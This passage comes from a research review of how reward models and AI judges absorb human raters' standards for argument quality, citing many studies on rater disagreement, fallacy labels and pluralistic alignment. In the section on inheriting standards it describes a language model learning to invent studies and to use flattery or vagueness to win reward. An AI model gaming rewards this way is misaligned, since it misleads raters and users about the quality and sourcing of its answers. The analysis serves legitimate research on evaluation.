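| Training labels | Gave the harmful response a higher reward | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
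| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases, even though raters who were asked about harm would presumably have rejected most of those responses. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. A dataset of arguments could have the same problem if some raters judged logic and others judged persuasiveness, either because their instructions differed or because they interpreted "better" differently.

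The researchers also trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each text. These models can detect some hidden context because a text that some raters love and others hate wins a moderate share of its comparisons with both good and bad texts. A mediocre text usually beats bad texts and loses to good ones. In one version of the method, the texts accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the "helpful" labels and 77% with the "harmless" labels, but only 53% with both. A low percentage is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the cause is different standards, different instructions or erratic raters.

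### Whose opinions the rewards match

Researchers have also examined trained reward models directly, mostly with opinion surveys and general questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven openly available reward models, partly on 493 questions from American opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle used each model to score every possible answer to a question, converted the rewards into percentages that add up to 100, and measured how closely these matched the distribution of answers in each group.

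How well a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is perfect. But the models largely matched the same groups better, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 on the American surveys. They matched people from the South with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worse.

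This could mean that the reward models reflect the views of particular groups, but it could also result from the method. If a model gives all the answers to a question similar rewards, the percentages will be nearly equal and so resemble the answers of whichever groups are most divided, even if the model doesn't favor any particular views. People with extreme views probably agree with one another more on political questions, so such a model would match them poorly.

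Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person from the target group, instructing the model to answer as a member of that group, or adding a survey question and answer about group membership. Effect sizes ranged from 0.064 to 0.148, and most models matched the group better without steering. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently. If they don't, developers can't assume that adding "judge this as a trade unionist would" to a prompt will change whose standard a reward model applies.

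Opinions on policy also differ from standards for judging arguments. Dutch students judged arguments more harshly when they attacked views the students shared. A reward model that has learned a group's opinions might likewise give lower scores to attacks on those opinions, but Elle did not test this.

### The language model underneath

Developers build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and training it on preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked possible one-word answers by their rewards. On the positive questions, the Llama-based models gave higher ranks to words about individual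 achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

Those models had also learned from different labels, so the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical labels and settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed about the same, and they still differed after about 77,000 comparisons. In a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after roughly 100,000 comparisons.

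This is good evidence that part of a reward model's standard can come from a source other than its raters. The labels were the same, so differences between raters can't explain the result. The result also fits the identification problem, since general preference data contain few comparisons that would determine whether love is better than freedom, and the starting model's leanings can persist where the labels don't determine an answer.

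The experiment used one-word answers, so the same gap may not appear between full arguments. But argument datasets are small by comparison. UKPConvArg1 has about 16,000 labelled pairs and Webis-ArgQuality-20 about 42,000 comparisons. Two reward models trained on the same one of these datasets from different starting models might rank an appeal to personal freedom and an appeal to family duty differently, even though they learned from the same raters. Labels that directly compared such appeals could override the starting model sooner than general labels did.

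### Inheriting a standard and exploiting a mistake

Raters might prefer arguments that cite a study because they think evidence is a good reason to believe something. If a reward model gives credit for real, relevant studies, it has learned the raters' standard. But raters seldom look the study up, so an invented one can earn the same label. A language model trained on the resulting rewards earns as much reward for inventing studies as for finding them. When it invents them, it exploits the raters' mistake, because they would withdraw their labels if they knew. Whether raters would stand by a judgment after checking distinguishes their standard from their mistakes, which is close to Govier's distinction between what an audience accepts and what it would accept on reflection.

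A reward model can also make mistakes of its own by relying on a feature that only happened to be common in the preferred texts. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had an AI model rewrite answers to general questions to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The four reward models tested had all learned from the same preference labels.

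The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Conflicts were most common for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%, and least common for list formatting, at about 15%. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

The training data partly explains the conflict. When only one of two responses used jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. If the responses differed in nothing else, that would correspond to a reward gap of only 0.18. But any positive gap makes a reward model score the response with jargon higher every time the rest of the text is equal, so a slight preference among raters becomes a consistent one in the model. The people in the experiment also hadn't labelled the training data, so some of the conflict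 could reflect a real difference in taste between the two groups.

Training a language model on the rewards can have a similar effect. In the standard method, which Christian and colleagues describe, the odds that the language model writes A and not B change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the language model was at first equally likely to write either argument, and the gap is the 0.85 learned from a panel that split 70 to 30. With β = 1, it would write A 70% of the time, in proportion to the raters' choices. With β = 5, it would do so almost 99% of the time. If the panel contained two standards, the minority's would nearly vanish from the output.

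Strong optimisation also makes a reward model's mistakes more harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes research by Gao and colleagues in which optimising against an imperfect reward model could make a language model worse by the measure that mattered. It also cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. This preference could be a mistake that flattery exploits, or some raters may sincerely think that a good answer should be supportive, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

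Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the rate for vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. But the rate rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The researchers had decided in advance that these features were faults, and the people in the experiment often disagreed with them about lists. Such a correction can remove a shortcut, but it can also replace the raters' standard with the researchers' own.

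Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest another possible source of error, which is that raters who spend weeks on distressing material or under heavy workloads might come to judge responses differently. If shared working conditions push many raters in the same direction, the effect won't average out as ordinary tiredness does, and checks on agreement won't detect it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the paper offers only predictions and a plan for testing them, so nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

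Researchers could test whether a language model has learned the raters' standard or learned to exploit their mistakes. They would train the model on the rewards, then show its highest-scoring arguments to the original raters, with enough time and information to check the claims. The model would have learned their standard if they still preferred those arguments, and learned to exploit their mistakes if they changed their minds after seeing that a source was invented.

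### Reward models tested on arguments

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave arguments to reward models trained on human preferences. They collected 1,039 short essays by contributors to *New York Times* debates and had five AI models write essays on the same questions. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five AI models typically argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Another was the only one in the group to argue that religious purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred.

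The researchers compared the rewards for essays whose main argument was shared with other essays and those whose main argument was unique. They also compared the rewards for human and AI essays that made the same argument. The table shows the percentage of debates in which each of two reward models favoured shared arguments over unique ones, and human essays over AI essays.

| Comparison | Skywork-Reward-V2 | ArmoRM |
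|---|---|---|
| Shared over unique argument, human essays | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| Shared over unique argument, AI essays | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| AI over human essay, same argument | 100% | 100% |
| AI over human wording of the main argument alone | 84.3% | 77.5% |

A Borda count might produce the preference for shared arguments, since it favours texts that win against many others over texts that a few raters love. But shared arguments may also be better, since several writers arrived at them independently, and some unique arguments are probably unique because they are weak. Kim and colleagues checked quality only with an AI judge, which scored the essays on the fifteen Dagstuhl qualities. The judge also favoured shared arguments, in 62.0% of debates for human essays and 63.7% for AI essays, but it may have the same leaning as the reward models. Without human judgments of the same essays, the results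 can't show whether the reward models inherited or exaggerated this preference.

The results for essays with the same argument more clearly reflect presentation. Both reward models favoured the AI essay in every debate, but their preference was weaker when they were given only the main argument. The AI essays followed a more regular pattern, often opening with a direct claim and ending with a proposal. Reward models trained on chatbots' answers may have learned to prefer this pattern, but newspaper readers may not share that preference.

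*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) compares human labels on arguments with the preferences of AI judges, which served as the reward for training a language model to argue about moral questions. The comparison used 15,000 pairs of arguments from IBM-Rank-30k and counted only pairs on which a judge gave the same answer with the arguments in either order. When the human scores differed by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smaller judge agreed with them 93.3% of the time and the larger one 95.0%. When the scores differed by 0.25 or less, agreement was 55.0% and 57.1%, close to chance.

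Human scores can differ by more than 0.75 only if most of the raters' weight favors one argument and opposes the other. The judges therefore agreed with people mainly where people agreed with one another, which is consistent with a shared standard for clear cases. Close scores are harder to interpret because, where a pair split the raters into groups, we can't tell from the merged scores which group a judge agreed with. The IBM weighting had also already reduced the influence of raters like Ruth.

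None of these experiments varied only the raters. Researchers could do this by adapting the method that Christian and colleagues used for starting models. Two groups would label the same large set of arguments, and researchers would train a reward model on each group's labels from the same starting model, then compare how the two models rank new arguments. They would also need to train two models on random halves of one group's labels to measure the difference that arises by chance. If the models trained on different groups differed much more than that, they would have learned something specific to their raters.

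## Training a model on fallacy labels that other models wrote and checked

Fallacy labels from people are expensive and often conflict, so some researchers have had language models write and check them. Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, used such labels to train two small models, Llama-2 and Mistral, to write sounder arguments. Their method, fallacy-informed preference optimization (FIPO), is an early one, and today's models are far stronger than those two. But the paper covers every step from label to output, so readers can ask whose standard of reasoning entered at each step.

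### How ChatGPT wrote the fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues started with 1,968 short arguments that people had written for or against various views. For each one, ChatGPT wrote four fallacious arguments on the same topic. Its prompt included the name of a type of fallacy, a definition and examples from the LOGIC dataset. The researchers ended up with 7,872 pairs, each with a human-written argument as the preferred one and a fallacious argument as the rejected one.

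The 13 types and their frequencies also come from LOGIC. Its examples come from teaching websites, so the frequencies probably reflect what teachers like to illustrate, although the researchers say they reflect how common each fallacy is in real life. Some types overlap. For example, a "fallacy of credibility" and a personal attack both target the speaker's character.

The researchers assumed that the human arguments were sound without checking them, and they list this as a limitation. One argument for legalising cannabis is "It's not a bad thing to make marijuana more available." A strict rater could call this circular, since it does little more than restate the conclusion. The fallacious counterpart, written by ChatGPT, is that nobody should worry about cannabis when poverty and hunger matter more. The second argument is worse, but a model trained on this pair learns to prefer one weak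 argument to another.

In every pair, a person wrote the preferred argument and ChatGPT wrote the rejected one. A model could therefore learn to avoid ChatGPT's style instead of its fallacies. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, and it was over 95% accurate. Experts rarely agree that closely about fallacies, so either ChatGPT's fallacies were unusually blatant or the classifier partly relied on style.

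### The two parts of the loss

FIPO adds a classification term to an existing method called contrastive preference optimization (CPO):

loss = preference term + 0.3 × classification term

The preference term is smaller when the model is more likely to write the human argument, and when it is less likely to write ChatGPT's. If P is the probability that the model would write an argument, and σ is the logistic function that the Bradley–Terry model also uses, the term is:

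−ln σ(0.1 × (ln P(human) − ln P(ChatGPT))) − ln P(human)

This term treats every fallacy alike. For the classification term, the researchers attached a classifier to the language model, which reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and gives a probability to each of the 13 types and to "not a fallacy". If q is the probability it gives to the correct label, the term is:

−w(not a fallacy) × ln q(human) − w(type) × ln q(ChatGPT)

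The weight w of each type is its share of the training data. Faulty generalization, which means drawing a conclusion about all cases from a few, has the largest weight, 0.18. "Not a fallacy" gets the same weight as the rarest type, which was probably about 0.025. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.18 × 0.69 ≈ 0.12 for a faulty generalization but only 0.025 × 0.69 ≈ 0.02 for a sound argument. The same mistake therefore counts about seven times as much in training when the argument is a faulty generalization as when it is sound.

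The model doesn't use the classifier when it writes. The classification term can affect the writing only because correcting the classifier's mistakes during training also changes the underlying language model.

### Results by GPT-4's count

GPT-4 checked the trained models' arguments on 400 test topics for the 13 fallacies. It also compared each argument with one from a baseline model trained only to imitate the human arguments. The researchers repeated the test with Llama-2 on 100 topics from another source. DPO, PPO and KTO are other standard methods of training on preferences.

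| Training method | Fallacies, Llama-2 | Fallacies, Mistral | Wins against baseline, Llama-2 | Fallacies on new topics, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.5% | 32.5% | | 58% |
| DPO | 31% | 33.75% | 61% | 61% |
| PPO | 26% | 29% | 49% | 52% |
| KTO | 27.75% | 27.75% | 46% | 44% |
| CPO | 28% | 30% | 52.5% | 63% |
| FIPO | 17% | 19.5% | 63.5% | 45% |

FIPO halved Llama-2's fallacy rate on the original topics, a drop too large to be chance. The whole improvement came from faulty generalizations, which fell from 27.5% to 7% of arguments, while all other fallacies together rose from 7% to 10%. Faulty generalization has the largest weight, and when the researchers removed the weights, the fallacy rate was 29%, about the same as for CPO alone. This fallacy is also much the same as hasty generalization, the label on which CoCoLoFa's two linguists agreed least.

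The improvement in generalizations didn't carry over to new topics, where GPT-4 found them in 18% of FIPO's arguments and 17% of the baseline's. FIPO's overall fallacy rate was still lower than the baseline's, mainly because it wrote no irrelevant arguments. KTO did as well without any information about types of fallacy.

Llama-2 also improved without any training. Its fallacy rate on 100 topics fell from 55% to 21% when the prompt defined fallacies, gave two examples and included an instruction not to commit any. So the model could already avoid much of what GPT-4 counted as a fallacy when the prompt specified the standard.

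Human raters ranked the methods differently from GPT-4. Against the Llama-2 baseline, CPO won 50.3% of comparisons and lost 40.3%, while FIPO won 46% and lost 23%. CPO had more wins, but if ties are excluded, FIPO won 67% of its comparisons and CPO 56%. The instructions told raters to choose the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and the stance, and an argument can do that while still generalising from a single case.

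### What the crowd workers confirmed

Because GPT-4 supplied the fallacy counts, Mouchel and colleagues asked people to check its verdicts. The raters were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through a crowd-work site. Three raters saw each argument with GPT-4's verdict and clicked "agree" or "disagree". The majority agreed with GPT-4 on 95.5% of arguments. Agreement among the raters was 0.64 on Randolph's kappa, which assumes that two people choosing at random between two options will match half the time.

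Raters who never read the arguments could have produced similar figures. If each rater clicked "agree" at random 90% of the time, two of them would give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Randolph's kappa would then be (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64, the same as the reported figure, and the majority would side with GPT-4 on about 97% of arguments. Cohen's kappa would be 0, because it corrects for how often raters choose each answer. The real raters may well have read carefully, and they would also have agreed with GPT-4 nearly always if it was nearly always right, but the published figures are consistent with both cases.

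The researchers had first tried independent labelling, in which three workers chose one of the 13 types or "not a fallacy" for each of 200 arguments, without seeing GPT-4's answer. A majority chose the same label for only 47% of the arguments. Part of the gap between 47% and 95.5% comes from the number of options, because three people who choose between two answers always produce a majority. The rest probably comes from asking workers to judge a label instead of choosing one. Several labels may fit one argument, and someone who would have chosen another label, or none, may still accept the one on the screen. Agreement with a label therefore shows that people find it acceptable, which is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it on their own.

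Mouchel and colleagues also labelled 200 arguments themselves. They labelled arguments as irrelevant more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often used the label "faulty generalization" where they used "false cause". GPT-4 thus tends to apply faulty generalization, the type that accounts for FIPO's improvement, more widely than the researchers would.

### Later datasets of model-written fallacies

More recent projects still use model-written fallacies. *MisSynth* (2025) uses them to improve fallacy classification, and *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) uses them to test how robust language models are to fallacies. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, people check each argument against a definition and written criteria for the intended type of fallacy. This demands more of raters than clicking "agree", but they still know which answer to expect. Singh and colleagues guarded against that problem by hiding fallacies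 among their sound arguments.

The choice of examples can also introduce a standard. According to *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), language models are good at writing surface-level fallacies but struggle with more complex ones. A model trained on such examples may learn to avoid only obvious mistakes. The mix of fallacies in a dataset can also depend on how its makers worded the prompt. In *DeflectBench* (2026), most models wrote personal attacks when the prompt defined three fallacies and let them choose. When the prompt asked them to deflect a point without naming any fallacy, they mostly changed the subject.

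### Language models as raters of arguments

Language models now commonly fill the role GPT-4 had in FIPO. Many studies have compared them with human raters of arguments, and the models are usually far more consistent. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) had two early models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, rate the Dagstuhl arguments several times. Alpha across the fifteen qualities was 0.40 among three experts and 0.37 among students, compared with 0.73 to 0.99 for repeated runs of the same model. Repeating a run is like asking the same person again, so agreement between runs doesn't show that anyone else shares the model's standard.

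The researchers also suggest adding model ratings to human ones to increase agreement. Adding one run of PaLM 2 lowered the experts' alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, but adding five runs raised it to 0.50. The experts agreed with each other no more than before, but with three experts and five runs, ten of the 28 pairs of raters compared PaLM 2 with itself.

Larger models can match people's rankings fairly well. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 experienced raters. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. But the stronger models gave lower scores, especially to speeches written by older programs. Five strong models also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those of expert human debaters. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so the preference could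 reflect a real difference in quality or a taste that the models share.

A model that often matches the majority can look better than a typical person when it is only about as good. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while the model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because a majority is more predictable than a single person. If two people agree 56% of the time, an average person should match the majority of a large pool up to about 67% of the time. The model therefore predicted the majority's choice only slightly better than a typical person would.

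Other results are weaker. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open-weight models on the comparisons in Webis-ArgQuality-20. The best model agreed with the human label 53% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 47%. Its reported kappa was 0.49, but random guessing, which should score about 0, scored 0.29, so the percentages are a safer guide. Only one person judged each pair, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed, and 53% could be poor or close to the rate at which people agree with each other.

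The legal studies suggest that models do best where people share a standard. In *LEXam* (2025), three experts' grades on law exam answers had an average correlation of 0.70, and a group of models agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with one another. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, and they agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Models acting as judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither graduate did. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 between model raters and the average scores of three people on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Nearly all the human scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little variation for a model to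 predict.

### Agreement between models

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, show that models can agree with one another without having found a standard that is independent of them. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rated responses in simulated debates, which people had also rated for a competition. The models' ratings correlated strongly, especially between models from the same company. Yet in one exchange, a user argued that the Earth is round and the system replied with more evidence that it is round. All six models passed the reply on all four criteria. The competition's raters failed it on all four because the system had taken the side it was supposed to oppose.

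Of the four criteria, "quality" had the greatest disagreement. According to the official labels, 24% of all responses met it, but only 15% to 18% of those the models passed did, so a response was less likely to meet the official standard if a model had approved it. A statistical method that estimates each model's reliability ranked the systems in the same order as a simple average of the six models' ratings. Like MACE, this method rewards agreement, so it can't detect an error that all the raters share.

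Models also differ in strictness. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people in the United States and three models to rate how logical CoCoLoFa comments were, from 1 to 5. People gave fallacious comments an average of 2.40 when they weren't told who had written them, but 3.35 when the comments were labelled as human-written. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label, which is an advantage. But their averages for sound comments ranged from 2.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.59 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.2 gave fallacious comments an average of 2.68, not far below Claude's average for sound ones. A fallacy count like FIPO's could therefore change considerably if a different model did the counting.

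Without a source label, people also separated sound from fallacious comments slightly better than any of the models did. The average ratings of the two kinds of comment differed by about 1.4 points for people, 1.2 for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other models.

### Where a model rater's standard comes from

A developer who replaces hired raters with a language model no longer depends on that particular panel. The model will give nearly the same answers next week, and irrelevant details such as a source label may influence it less. But its standard still comes partly from the people who wrote the text it learned from and the people who supplied the preference labels used to train it afterwards. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models used as evaluators have strong preferences for features such as structured formatting, and they traced similar preferences in reward models to accidental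 patterns in the training data. A user of a commercial model usually can't find out who supplied its preference labels or what instructions they followed.

People also choose the instructions, so someone has to pick a standard for the model, though it is easy to change. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, are optimistic about models as raters, but acknowledge that a model has no information by default about what to prioritise in a given setting. GPT-3.5's ratings of the Dagstuhl arguments were closer to the experts' when it was given the experts' guidelines, and closer to the students' when it was given the simpler guidelines written for students.

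When human raters apply different standards, their labels disagree, and researchers can investigate why. PaLM 2 agrees with itself almost perfectly, but that agreement doesn't reveal where people disagreed in its training data. In this respect, using models as raters mostly hides the dependence on human raters rather than removing it.

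## Making the audience part of the training signal

A single reward score doesn't show whose standard it reflects. Some researchers instead keep each rater's labels separate and tell the model whose judgment to predict. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey this work in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and point out that it has several aims. For example, if 70% of a city's residents find an argument for car-free streets convincing, a model could describe both reactions, predict how shopkeepers would react, or call the argument convincing in 70% of its answers.

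A model can predict the overall preference correctly while getting each group's preference wrong. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts 50% overall, so checking it against pooled labels would never reveal the mistake.

### Predicting each rater's label

*Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (Heinisch, Orlikowski et al., 2023) compared five designs for predicting how each of five raters would label an argument. In one dataset, the raters judged the concreteness of comments by German residents on traffic planning. In the other, they judged whether an argument's conclusion was justified by its premise (validity) and whether it added anything to the premise (novelty). The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the raters and multiplied by 100.

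| Design | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Shared model with a separate final layer for each rater | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Shared model with a learned profile of each rater | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Learned profiles, with a separate text-reading model for each rater | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| A wholly separate model for each rater | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |

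The shared model with profiles did best, with an F1 for novelty 43% higher than the majority model's. But it gave nearly the same labels for all five raters, so most of its advantage can't come from capturing their differences. It may come from having more training data, since the shared model learned from about 2,150 individual validity labels and the majority model from at most 746, one per argument.

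The design with a separate text-reading model for each rater did predict disagreement. One German comment said only that cars were blocking a bike lane. Two raters labelled it highly concrete, two moderately concrete and one barely concrete. This design predicted four of the five labels correctly, and the other designs each predicted two. Heinisch and colleagues suggest that a rater who knows which lanes cars usually block might find such a short comment concrete. That would be a difference in the raters' starting points. The same design did especially well on the rater whose labels correlated most closely with text length, so a separate component for each rater can learn a habit as easily as a standard.

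Models of individual raters also seem to work worst for those who need them most, the raters who disagree with others. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of model on a large collection of datasets with ratings on ordered scales in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*. The models were generally better at predicting raters who tended to agree with others, but raters who had supplied more labels were not significantly easier to predict. Someone like Ruth, who wanted evidence when the rest of her panel wanted arguments that would move an audience, may remain hard to model even after labelling a great deal.

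### Predicting where raters will disagree

A developer may only need to know whether an argument will divide people. Homayounirad and colleagues tried two ways of predicting whether four raters would disagree about the values behind an argument. Predicting each rater's labels and checking whether they differed gave an F1 of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Training a model directly on whether the raters had disagreed gave an F1 of 0.80 in the best version. The comparison slightly favours direct training because the researchers could balance its data with paraphrased examples, which they couldn't do for the other method.

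The output is a warning that a developer could use to decide which arguments need more raters, or a moderator could use to decide when to ask people what they mean. But it doesn't show who will disagree or whether either side is mistaken, and the method has not yet been shown to work for judgments of quality.

### Simulated evaluators

*A Multi-persona Framework for Argument Quality Assessment* (Jin, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes MPAQ, a system that replaces real raters with invented ones. For each argument, MPAQ generates four relevant evaluators and each one's view of the argument's strengths and weaknesses. It then generates a score for each evaluator and averages the four. An argument that banning cannabis violates people's right to choose what they put in their bodies scored 0.80 from a legal scholar, 0.78 from a sociologist, 0.75 from a public health expert and 0.71 from an economist.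 The average was 0.76, which matched the human score to two decimal places.

On IBM-Rank-30k, MPAQ's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.641, compared with 0.621 for the best earlier method. A version without personas reached 0.620, and averaging four runs of it gave 0.629. So averaging alone could account for a little under half of MPAQ's improvement over a single run without personas.

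The personas are also a weak substitute for an audience. IBM's dataset has only one merged score per argument, so Jin and colleagues trained every persona to predict that score. They assumed that the average score from raters who share a background would be close to the average from all raters, but that is the point in dispute. In one test, two personas considered only strengths and two only weaknesses, yet the gap between the higher strengths score and the lower weaknesses score averaged just 0.049. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't compare the personas with real people because the data contain no rater profiles. MPAQ predicts the merged score a little better and gives reasons for it, but it doesn't show what real economists or sociologists would think.

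### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the user choose the panel. They worked with ratings of how toxic online comments are, not with arguments, but Heinisch and colleagues borrowed the design for their learned profiles. The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score from the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to.
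2. The user fills twelve seats, for example with six women and six men.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the real raters, and averages the predicted scores of each jury's members.
4. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a model trained on pooled labels. A version given only each rater's groups was off by 0.81. Information about groups therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, and information about individuals accounted for the rest. The pooled model was also much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

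Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, which changed 13.6% of the verdicts on whether a comment was toxic. Raters had disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed. But Gordon and colleagues compared the juries' verdicts with those of a different model, so some may have changed because jury learning predicts people better rather than because of who sat on the jury. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries drawn at random from all the raters would separate the two effects.

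The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If replacing one liberal juror with a conservative changed the verdict on an argument from "convincing" to "unconvincing", a user would know not to treat the verdict as universal.

Few argument datasets could support such a system. Romberg and colleagues found only five that record personal information about individual raters, not counting one that has a single rater per argument.

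| What people judged | Raters | Judgments per item | What the dataset records about raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media arguments | 637 | 20 | Personality, age, gender, politics, religion, income and others |
| *New York Times* editorials | 24 | 6 | Politics and personality |
| Arguments from a German political platform | 674 | 1 to 147 | Position on the topic |
| Comments by people moderating online discussions | 90 | 9 | Race, gender, age, position on the topic and others |
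| Pairs of debate arguments (UKPConvArg1) | 3,900 | 5 | Position on the topic |

The datasets with many raters have little data on each rater. The social media dataset has 100 items and 637 raters, who judged about three items each on average. UKPConvArg1 has about 20 judgments per rater.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

A reward model can also take the rater's group or identity as an input, so that the same argument can receive different rewards for different people. Elle found that adding information about a group to an ordinary reward model's prompt has little effect, so researchers usually train reward models to account for these differences. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate reward models for groups of workers matched those groups better, though it describes the work as preliminary.

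Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this:

- *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's labels, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and trains a further copy on each minority group's labels.
- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that each type of person has their own reward function. The model sees a few of a new person's choices and infers the function from them, so nobody has to name the person's group.
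- *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires a reward model to predict preferences equally well for every demographic group. This protects minorities from neglect, but a model that is equally bad for everyone would also pass.
- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each output's reward with what its preference group usually gives. If lenient raters average 0.8 and strict ones 0.4, a score of 0.7 from the lenient group counts as poor and 0.5 from the strict group as good. This stops easily pleased groups from dominating training. It also discards information if the strict group is right that most of the arguments are bad.

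Some researchers look for groups of raters in the labels themselves. In *ARGUS* (2026), seven students marked which argumentative texts contained a story, and sorting the students by agreement produced two groups with kappas of 0.50 and 0.61. Sorting them this way was bound to make agreement within the groups look better. The students also kept the same order from strictest to most lenient across the dataset, so the groups may differ only in how readily they call something a story. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether such groups reappear in new samples and predict answers to new questions before treating them as communities with a shared outlook.

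### Combining the groups' scores

A developer with separate scores for each group must still combine them to give everyone the same answer. For example, argument P might score 0.9 with a group that makes up 70% of the population and 0.2 with the rest, while argument Q scores 0.6 with both groups.

| Rule | P | Q | Better argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 0.69 | 0.60 | P |
| Share of people who prefer it, if everyone shares their group's scores | 70% | 30% | P |
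| Average over groups, with equal weight | 0.55 | 0.60 | Q |
| Score with the least satisfied group | 0.20 | 0.60 | Q |

The average over people depends on the groups' relative sizes. P wins only while the first group makes up more than about 57% of the population. If a company's raters are 70% graduates but its users are 50% graduates, a difference in preferences between graduates and others could produce the wrong winner even by the company's own rule.

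Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but the result then depends on how the developer draws the groups. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without anybody changing their mind. If the developer divides the 70% group into older and younger members, and both subgroups still give P 0.9, P's average rises to 0.67 and P beats Q.

Scoring an argument by its least satisfied group isn't affected by that split, and it protects a minority that the average would ignore. But it lets any group, however small or mistaken, determine the score. Religious raters with the bias that Feather found, for example, could lower the score of a valid argument because they disliked its conclusion. The rule is also sensitive to noise. Suppose ten groups would each give an argument an average score of 0.6 with enough raters, but each has only five, whose scores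 have a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten averages would typically be about 0.4.

All the rules except the head-to-head vote also assume that a score of 0.6 means the same thing in every group. If one group just marks more harshly than the others, it will usually look like the least satisfied group.

### Approval across divided groups

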